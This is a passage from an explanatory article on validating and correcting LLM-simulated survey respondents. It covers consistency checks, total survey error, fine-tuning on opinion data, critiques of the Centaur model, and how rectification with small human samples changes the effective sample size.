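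The second is that the model's errors must not distort the quantity being estimated. Suppose Democrats and Republicans both give an average of $50 to a charity, and a model predicts $52 for Democrats and $48 for Republicans. With equal numbers in each party, the overall average is exactly right and each group is off by only 4%. But the simulation shows a $4 difference between the parties that doesn't exist. In general, if Z is the characteristic being studied and ε is the model's error, a simple regression on Z is off by

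bias = Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z)

Highly accurate predictions can still produce biased estimates. In a test that Hullman and colleagues cite, predictions that were 90% accurate produced an estimate with a bias of roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. To rule out such errors in a new study, a researcher would need to know how people answer it, which would make the simulation unnecessary.

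The best reply is that all research depends on some transfer of this kind. Researchers use small pilots to plan large studies, and use students' choices in a laboratory to learn about other people's choices elsewhere. Requiring proof that the errors are harmless would rule out these methods too. Transfer can also be tested, as Manning and Horton did by drawing their economic games at random from a defined set. Hullman and colleagues accept this design even if the model has memorised some of the games.

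This reply works well for pilot studies, because a later human study can expose a mistake, but it is weaker when the simulation replaces the human study. Researchers also have long experience of how human samples can mislead them, whereas a model's failures are harder to anticipate. In a large set of replications by Cui and colleagues, the share of main effects that a model reproduced fell from 77% to 42% when the topic was socially sensitive, such as race or gender.

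Even pilot studies run on a model can go badly wrong if the validation looked only at effects that exist. The models that Cui and colleagues tested reproduced up to 81% of the significant main effects in 156 experiments, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that weren't significant in people. Suppose a researcher screens 100 possible effects, of which 10 are real. A model with these rates would flag about 8 of the real effects and 75 of the others. Only about one in ten flagged effects would be real, which is no better than choosing at random. This example is pessimistic, since both rates are the highest any model reached and some of the non-significant effects may be real, but it shows why a validation study should also test effects that people don't show.

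### Checks that need little human data

Some failures are visible before anyone runs a survey. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, propose checking whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. Suppose a model simulates men and women rating how harmful a claim is, from 1 to 6. The men average 2 and the women average 4. If the model then gives 5 as the average person's rating, something must be wrong, because the average of a population made up of these two groups has to lie between 2 and 4. With q for the share of men,

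average = q × men's average + (1 − q) × women's average

and an average of 5 would require q to be −0.5.

The weak version of the test requires q to lie between 0 and 1 on a set proportion of claims. The strong version also requires q to be the same for every claim on a topic. If one claim implies a population that is 10% men and another implies 90%, the answers can't all describe the same population.

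Neumann and colleagues tested 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt on divisive subjects such as abortion and immigration. Only 12 passed the weak test when 80% of claims had to pass, and 19 passed the strong test. But a failure isn't always serious. If men average 3.0 and women 3.1, an overall average of 3.2 is impossible but only slightly off.

Passing a consistency test doesn't show that a model's answers are accurate. If its simulated answers average 2 for men, 4 for women and 3 for an equal mix of both, they are consistent, even if real men average 5 and real women 6.

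A second check compares the simulated differences with what experts expect. Men and women should agree that "A circle is round" is harmless but differ on claims about abortion. None of the nine models met both expectations. GPT-4 showed no significant gender difference on either kind of claim, while one version of GPT-3.5 showed a gap of 3.42 points on abortion and a small but significant one on the harmless claims. The abortion gap passes the check, although it is probably a gross exaggeration. A simulation can pass by reproducing stereotypes, and the twins' response to the organ donation question would also have passed. These checks are useful for rejecting a simulation early, but they can't replace a comparison with people.

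### Total survey error for simulations

A single accuracy score doesn't show what went wrong. Survey researchers have long used the total survey error framework, which separates errors in who answers from errors in how their answers are measured. According to *Answering the persona, not the person*, Sen and colleagues (2026) adapted it to simulations as TS2E, which traces errors to the stages of designing a simulation. The illustrative examples in the last column don't come from Sen and colleagues.

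| Source of error | In a human survey | In a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The survey can't reach some people | No persona represents them |
| Sampling | An unlucky draw of people | An unlucky draw of personas |
| Non-response | People decline to take part | The model refuses or gives invalid replies |
| Validity | The question misses the intended attitude | The model misreads the question |
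| Measurement | Wording or option order shifts answers | So do the prompt format and temperature |
| Processing | Someone codes an answer wrongly | The parser records the wrong option |

The framework also separates random error, which shrinks as the sample grows, from bias, which doesn't. In Sen and colleagues' case study of votes in the 2024 American election, performance depended most strongly and consistently on whether the persona included attitudes such as party identification and ideology. This suggests improving the persona first, at least for votes. But errors from different stages can cancel out, so fixing one may make the overall result look worse.

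### Measurement or forecast?

A validation study also needs to show different things depending on whether a silicon sample is meant to be a measurement or a forecast. A measurement puts a number on something that already exists, such as current public opinion, while a forecast predicts an outcome that hasn't happened yet, such as an election result. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, asks whether polls are measurements or forecasts, and finds the same split in research on silicon samples.

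If a silicon sample is a forecast, it doesn't matter that nobody was interviewed. Forecasters can, for example, predict elections from economic growth and a president's approval rating. But the sample needs a record of predictions made in advance, and it should beat simpler forecasts. Recht considers language models excellent at prediction and mentions a study by Eva Vivalt in which the models predicted the results of randomised trials surprisingly well.

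To count as a measurement, a silicon sample's answers must depend on what people currently think, even if it has a good record. A scandal that broke yesterday could change a human poll's result today, but a model trained last year wouldn't react unless someone told it the news, and even then it would be predicting people's reaction. It therefore makes more sense to treat a silicon sample as a forecast of what a survey would find. The contrast with human polls isn't absolute, as Recht notes, because pollsters also use models to correct for people who don't respond.

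A validation study can mislead if it measures a different kind of accuracy from the one a researcher needs. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, simulated Europeans' attitudes to AI with four models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest errors for individuals, but other models sometimes came closer to the spread of human answers. The best model would therefore depend on whether a researcher wanted to fill in missing answers or describe disagreement.

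### A checklist for published claims

1. **Target:** Did the simulation match overall results, groups, relations between questions or individuals, and which of these does your use require?
2. **Contamination:** Could the model have seen the human results, or earlier results that nearly give them away?
3. **Set-ups:** How many models, prompts and settings did the researchers try, and did they choose the reported one in advance?
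4. **Comparison:** Does the score beat a trivial method, and how close is it to people's agreement with themselves?
5. **False alarms:** Did the test include effects or differences that people don't show?
6. **Missing answers:** How many refusals and invalid replies did the researchers drop?
7. **Version:** Which model version did they use, and is it the one you would use?
8. **Transfer:** How similar are your questions and population to those in the test?

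## Can training or a small human sample correct the errors?

Researchers who have some human answers can use them to correct a simulation as well as check it. They can train the model further on those answers, called fine-tuning, which changes the answers it simulates. Or they can leave the model as it is, measure its error on a small human sample and correct the final estimate by that amount, a method called rectification. Rectification doesn't change the simulated answers, but it works even when the model is badly wrong.

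### Training on answer distributions

In SubPOP, the training set that Suh and colleagues built, each example pairs a group and a question with the share of the group that chose each option. Training then adjusts the model to reduce

loss = Σₖ hₖ log(hₖ / mₖ)

where hₖ is the share of the group that chose option k and mₖ is the probability the model gives it. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence again. If 30% of a group choose an option and the model gives it 3%, that option adds 0.69 to the loss. Raising the model's figure to 15% cuts this to 0.21. A model can't do well on this measure by betting everything on the most popular answer.

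Suh and colleagues trained four base models this way. Compared with the best prompt, training reduced the models' distance from the human answers by 32% to 40% on OpinionQA and by 34% to 42% on questions from the General Social Survey. (The abstract's figure of up to 46% is higher than the paper's results table supports.) The gains also carried over to new groups. For Llama 2 7B, training closed 47% of the gap between the prompted model and a resample of real people for the 22 groups in the training data, and 45% for age groups, which weren't in the training data.

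Suh and colleagues tested whether training had only taught the models more about Americans in general. They compared each education group's answers with the models' predictions for the other education groups. Before training, it made little difference which group the prompt named. After training, predictions for one group matched another group's answers better the closer the two groups were in education. Real groups' answers also resemble each other more when the groups are closer in education. Only two of the six education groups had been in the training data.

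More data would help, but slowly. Training on a quarter of SubPOP gave 72% to 78% of the improvement from training on all of it. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data, or roughly 80,000 questions, would lower Mistral 7B's distance from 0.096 to 0.07, compared with 0.031 for a resample of real respondents.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, trained models on SubPOP and had them simulate individual answers to three new questions. For daily calorie intake, the average was off by 181%, compared with 88% for models given only demographic facts in the prompt. For two Pew opinion questions, the errors were 45% and 33%, about the same as with the demographic prompt (48% and 31%). This is a harsh test, since SubPOP trains models to predict a group's opinions, not an individual's calorie intake. But the results suggest that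 training on polls doesn't produce a better simulator for every purpose.

### Training on individual answers

Park and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 27B on individual people's answers. Each example contained a participant's interview and survey answers with some answers removed, and the model learned to fill them in. They trained on four fifths of the participants, tested on the rest, and repeated this until everyone had been in a test group.

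| | Information about the person | Survey answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, prompted only | Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Decision trees | Demographic facts | 62.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, trained | Demographic facts | 62.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, prompted only | Interview and survey answers | 69.0% |
| Decision trees | Demographic facts and survey answers | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, prompted only | Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
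| Qwen 3.5 27B, trained | Interview and survey answers | 75.2% |
| Same people two weeks later | – | 79.5% |

With demographic facts alone, the trained language model and the decision trees did equally well, and neither did much better than always giving the most common answer (59.3%). There is probably little more to learn from those facts. With rich personas, training improved a fairly small open model by six points, and it outperformed both Claude and the trees. The language model beat the trees partly because it can process text directly. When Park and colleagues gave the trees a numerical summary of each interview instead of survey answers, the trees got only 61.6% right.

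Training also reduced most of the distortions, but again mainly with rich personas. The standard deviation of the trained model's answers was 0.90 times the human value when personas included interviews and survey answers. With demographics alone it was 0.71 times, almost the same as for prompted Claude (0.70).

The results for the study's five experiments look even better, but they should be read cautiously. Claude exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2 with demographic personas and 4.9 with rich ones, while the trained model's median ratio of predicted to human effects was 1.0. However, the trained model had learned from other participants in the same experiments, and in one of them it predicted no effect where people showed a clear one. The version trained on demographics predicted no effect for three of the four real effects. Park and colleagues' measure counts this as closing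 86% of the gap, because a ratio of 0 is closer to 1 than 8.2 is.

All these models, like the trees, learned from about 840 other people's answers to the same questions they had to predict. They are therefore useful for filling in missing answers, but their results give little evidence of how well they would predict answers to questions nobody has asked yet. Training GPT-4.1 on Twin-2K-500 brought no overall gain on the new questions in Peng and colleagues' mega-study.

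### Centaur

The best-known attempt to train a model on behaviour is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of over ten million decisions from 160 psychological experiments, according to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*. Each record gives, in plain text, the instructions and then what the participant saw and chose in every round. In one experiment, people choose which trees to plant in two gardens and use the points they win to learn which kinds grow best in each.

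Centaur predicted people's choices better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments, a result that the critical commentary *Centaur: A model without a theory* acknowledges. It also did well with new participants and some new tasks. Binz and colleagues say it can simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. Hullman and colleagues cite this as an example of a very broad claim based on a sample of tasks.

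Critics suspect that Centaur relies on shortcuts. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu removed crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still did much better than the cognitive models. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) made larger changes to the prompts for the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. Centaur beat the cognitive models on all four when the instructions were deleted, and also when they were replaced with an order always to answer "J". When Liu and Ding deleted everything except the participant's sequence of choices, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two of the four.

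Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions. But its predictions were significantly worse in all three conditions than with the original text, so the instructions and context evidently affect its predictions to some extent.

The instruction to answer "J" is also a questionable test. The participant in the record that follows it pressed other keys too, so a good predictor of that participant should ignore the instruction.

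The criticism matters more for simulated respondents than for Centaur's original purpose. Much of Centaur's success seems to come from having a person's earlier choices as input, and someone who answers a survey or plays a single round of a game hasn't made any. This fits Centaur's imperfect match with people in the 11-20 game, which they play only once.

### Correcting the estimate

Rectification starts from a simple identity. Let y be a person's answer and ŷ the model's answer for the same person. Since y = ŷ + (y − ŷ), the same holds for averages over a whole population:

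average human answer = average simulated answer + average difference (human minus simulated)

This is true for any model, however bad. A researcher can estimate the average simulated answer from a large number N of simulated respondents, which cost little, and the average difference from a small number n of real people whom the model also simulates:

estimate = (1/N) Σ ŷᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − ŷⱼ)

Suppose 62% of 10,000 simulated answers support a policy. For a sample of 200 real people, the model predicted 60% support, but 52% were in favour. The model overestimated support by 8 points in this sample, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 8 = 54%.

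Rectification adds two points to the human sample's 52%, giving an estimate of 54%. The model predicted 60% support among these 200 people but 62% in the population, which suggests that the sample happens to include a few too many opponents.

The 200 people need to be a random sample of the population that the simulated respondents represent. Suppose the model overstates support by 2 points among people under 50 and by 14 points among older people. If each group is half of the population, the average error is 8 points. But if 80% of the human sample is under 50, the measured error is only 4.4 points, and the corrected estimate is 57.6% instead of 54%. Researchers can correct for this by weighting the answers if they know how likely each person was to be included. They usually don't know this for internet volunteers, so the correction then depends on further assumptions.

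The model also must not have learned from the answers of these 200 people, since its error on them would then be unusually small. If it has learned from similar questions, or even from other people's answers to the same question, that contamination doesn't bias a rectified estimate, though it can ruin a validation study.

### What rectification saves

The formula above trusts the model's clue about the sample completely, which is a mistake if the model is poor at telling people apart. Hullman and colleagues describe a version that multiplies every simulated answer by a weight λ. With λ = 0 the estimate is just the human average, and with λ = 1 it is the formula above. If there are many simulated answers, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample:

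variance ≈ Var(y − λŷ) / n = [Var(y) − 2λ Cov(y, ŷ) + λ² Var(ŷ)] / n

This is smallest when λ = Cov(y, ŷ) / Var(ŷ). Substituting that value gives

variance ≈ (1 − r²) × Var(y) / n

where r is the correlation between human and simulated answers across people. The human sample alone has a variance of Var(y) / n, so the n people are now worth n / (1 − r²). This is the effective sample size, the number of people who would give the same precision without a model.

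| Correlation | Variance compared with people alone | 200 people are worth about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 200 |
| 0.2 | 96% | 208 |
| 0.4 | 84% | 238 |
| 0.6 | 64% | 312 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 556 |

The formula doesn't include the model's average error, so a simulation that is 30 points off can save as many interviews as one that gets the topline exactly right, provided that it ranks people equally well. But simulations are worst at ranking people. The digital twins in the mega-study had an average correlation of about 0.2, which would save a pollster eight interviews out of 200.

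Richer personas can raise the correlation, but they require detailed information about everyone in the large simulated sample, not just the 200 people. A census can supply age and education for thousands of people, but not interviews. High savings are therefore most realistic for organisations that already have a well-studied panel.

Always using λ = 1 can make the estimate less precise. If simulated answers vary as much as human ones and the correlation between them is 0.2, the estimate's variance rises by 60%, and a sample of 200 people gives only as much precision as 125 people would without the simulated answers.

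In practice, simulated answers have only modestly reduced the number of human answers needed. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Broska and colleagues that combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The combined data gave estimates at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions alone would have given. For a simple average, a correlation of about 0.35 between human and simulated decisions would produce the same gain.

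### Dividing a limited number of human answers

Krsteski and colleagues tested training and rectification together, using 100 human answers for the correction. Their three questions covered daily calories, whether people live better than their parents did, and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. Each question's error is a percentage of the true average, and the table shows the mean across the three questions. The corrected figures use the best weight.

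| How the model produced its answers | Error, uncorrected | Error, corrected | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts in the prompt | 55.6% | 4.3% | 2.6% to 6.1% |
| Personas based on earlier answers | 50.8% | 5.4% | 1.0% to 14.2% |
| Training on earlier answers to the survey | 34.7% | 2.8% | 1.0% to 2.8% |
| Training on SubPOP | 86.2% | 3.5% | 1.3% to 1.9% |

Most of the large drop in error came from the 100 people's answers. The best weight on the model's answers (λ) averaged 0.15 for calories, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates came almost entirely from the human answers. With λ = 1, every method made the estimates less precise than the human answers alone, reducing the effective sample size by 14% to 73%.

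Party affiliation, a simpler predictor, might have reduced the number of people needed by more than the model did. It alone had a correlation of 0.51 with people's answers about the Supreme Court. Even allowing for the limited number of other participants, the formula suggests that using party instead of the model would have made the sample of 100 people as precise as a sample of about 128. The best of the four simulations made it as precise as a sample of fewer than 103.

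The correction also shifts everyone's answers by the same amount, so it can make some groups' results worse. In a test on the calorie data, it reduced the error for six of seven groups, including men (from 13.9% to 8.7%), but raised it for women (from 4.6% to 7.3%). Correcting each group separately would require enough human answers from each group.

Krsteski and colleagues then divided 1,000 human answers about calories between training and correction. The error was lowest with 200 answers for training and 800 for correction. The average error was 1.2% when they used 200 or fewer answers for training and 3.0% when they used 600 or more. Using 600 or more also raised the gain in effective sample size, but only from 0.3% to 1.2%. If that gain applies to the answers left for correction, it amounts to fewer than five extra people, and averaging all 1,000 answers would be more precise than any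 of these splits. Training makes more sense when the answers come from earlier surveys that are already paid for, or when the researcher needs a model for follow-up questions.

Hullman and colleagues raise the same problem for rectification in general, arguing that a researcher with enough human answers to measure the model's error may not need the model. They see the strongest case for rectification in research where precision matters a lot and participants are expensive, such as trials of health interventions.

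### How many people is a model worth?

Rectification requires human answers to the question being studied. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, developed a method for cases where there are none, but where people have answered similar questions before. It works like this:

1. Simulate many answers to each of the earlier questions.
2. Calculate a confidence interval from the first k simulated answers to each question, and widen it by a fixed factor.
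3. Find the largest k at which the intervals still contain the human average often enough, for example for 95% of questions.

As k, the number of simulated answers, grows, the interval narrows around the model's average rather than the human one. If 40% of people support something and the model's figure is 60%, an interval based on a handful of simulated answers will include 40%, but one based on thousands won't. The largest k for which the interval still reliably includes the human figure, adjusted for the widening, is the number of human respondents the model can stand in for.

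Huang and colleagues tested eight models on 385 opinion questions from OpinionQA. GPT-4o did best, giving as much information as about 58 real respondents, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The newer GPT-5 mini ranked below all three. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models had to simulate whether pupils would answer correctly, each gave only as much information as about 20 pupils or fewer. A poll of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and one of 20 people about 22 points. Anyone who simulates 10,000 respondents and reports a margin of one point therefore greatly overstates the simulation's precision.

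These figures are averages over many questions, so a model may be worth far more or far less on any single question. They also apply only to new questions that resemble the earlier ones, which again raises the question of whether past accuracy carries over.

A pollster with 200 human answers can't simply add the 58 people that GPT-4o's answers are worth, because Huang and colleagues' method measures how far off the model's overall level of support tends to be. Rectification discards that level and uses only the differences the model predicts between people. Huang and colleagues suggest combining their method with ones that correct bias, but leave this to future research.
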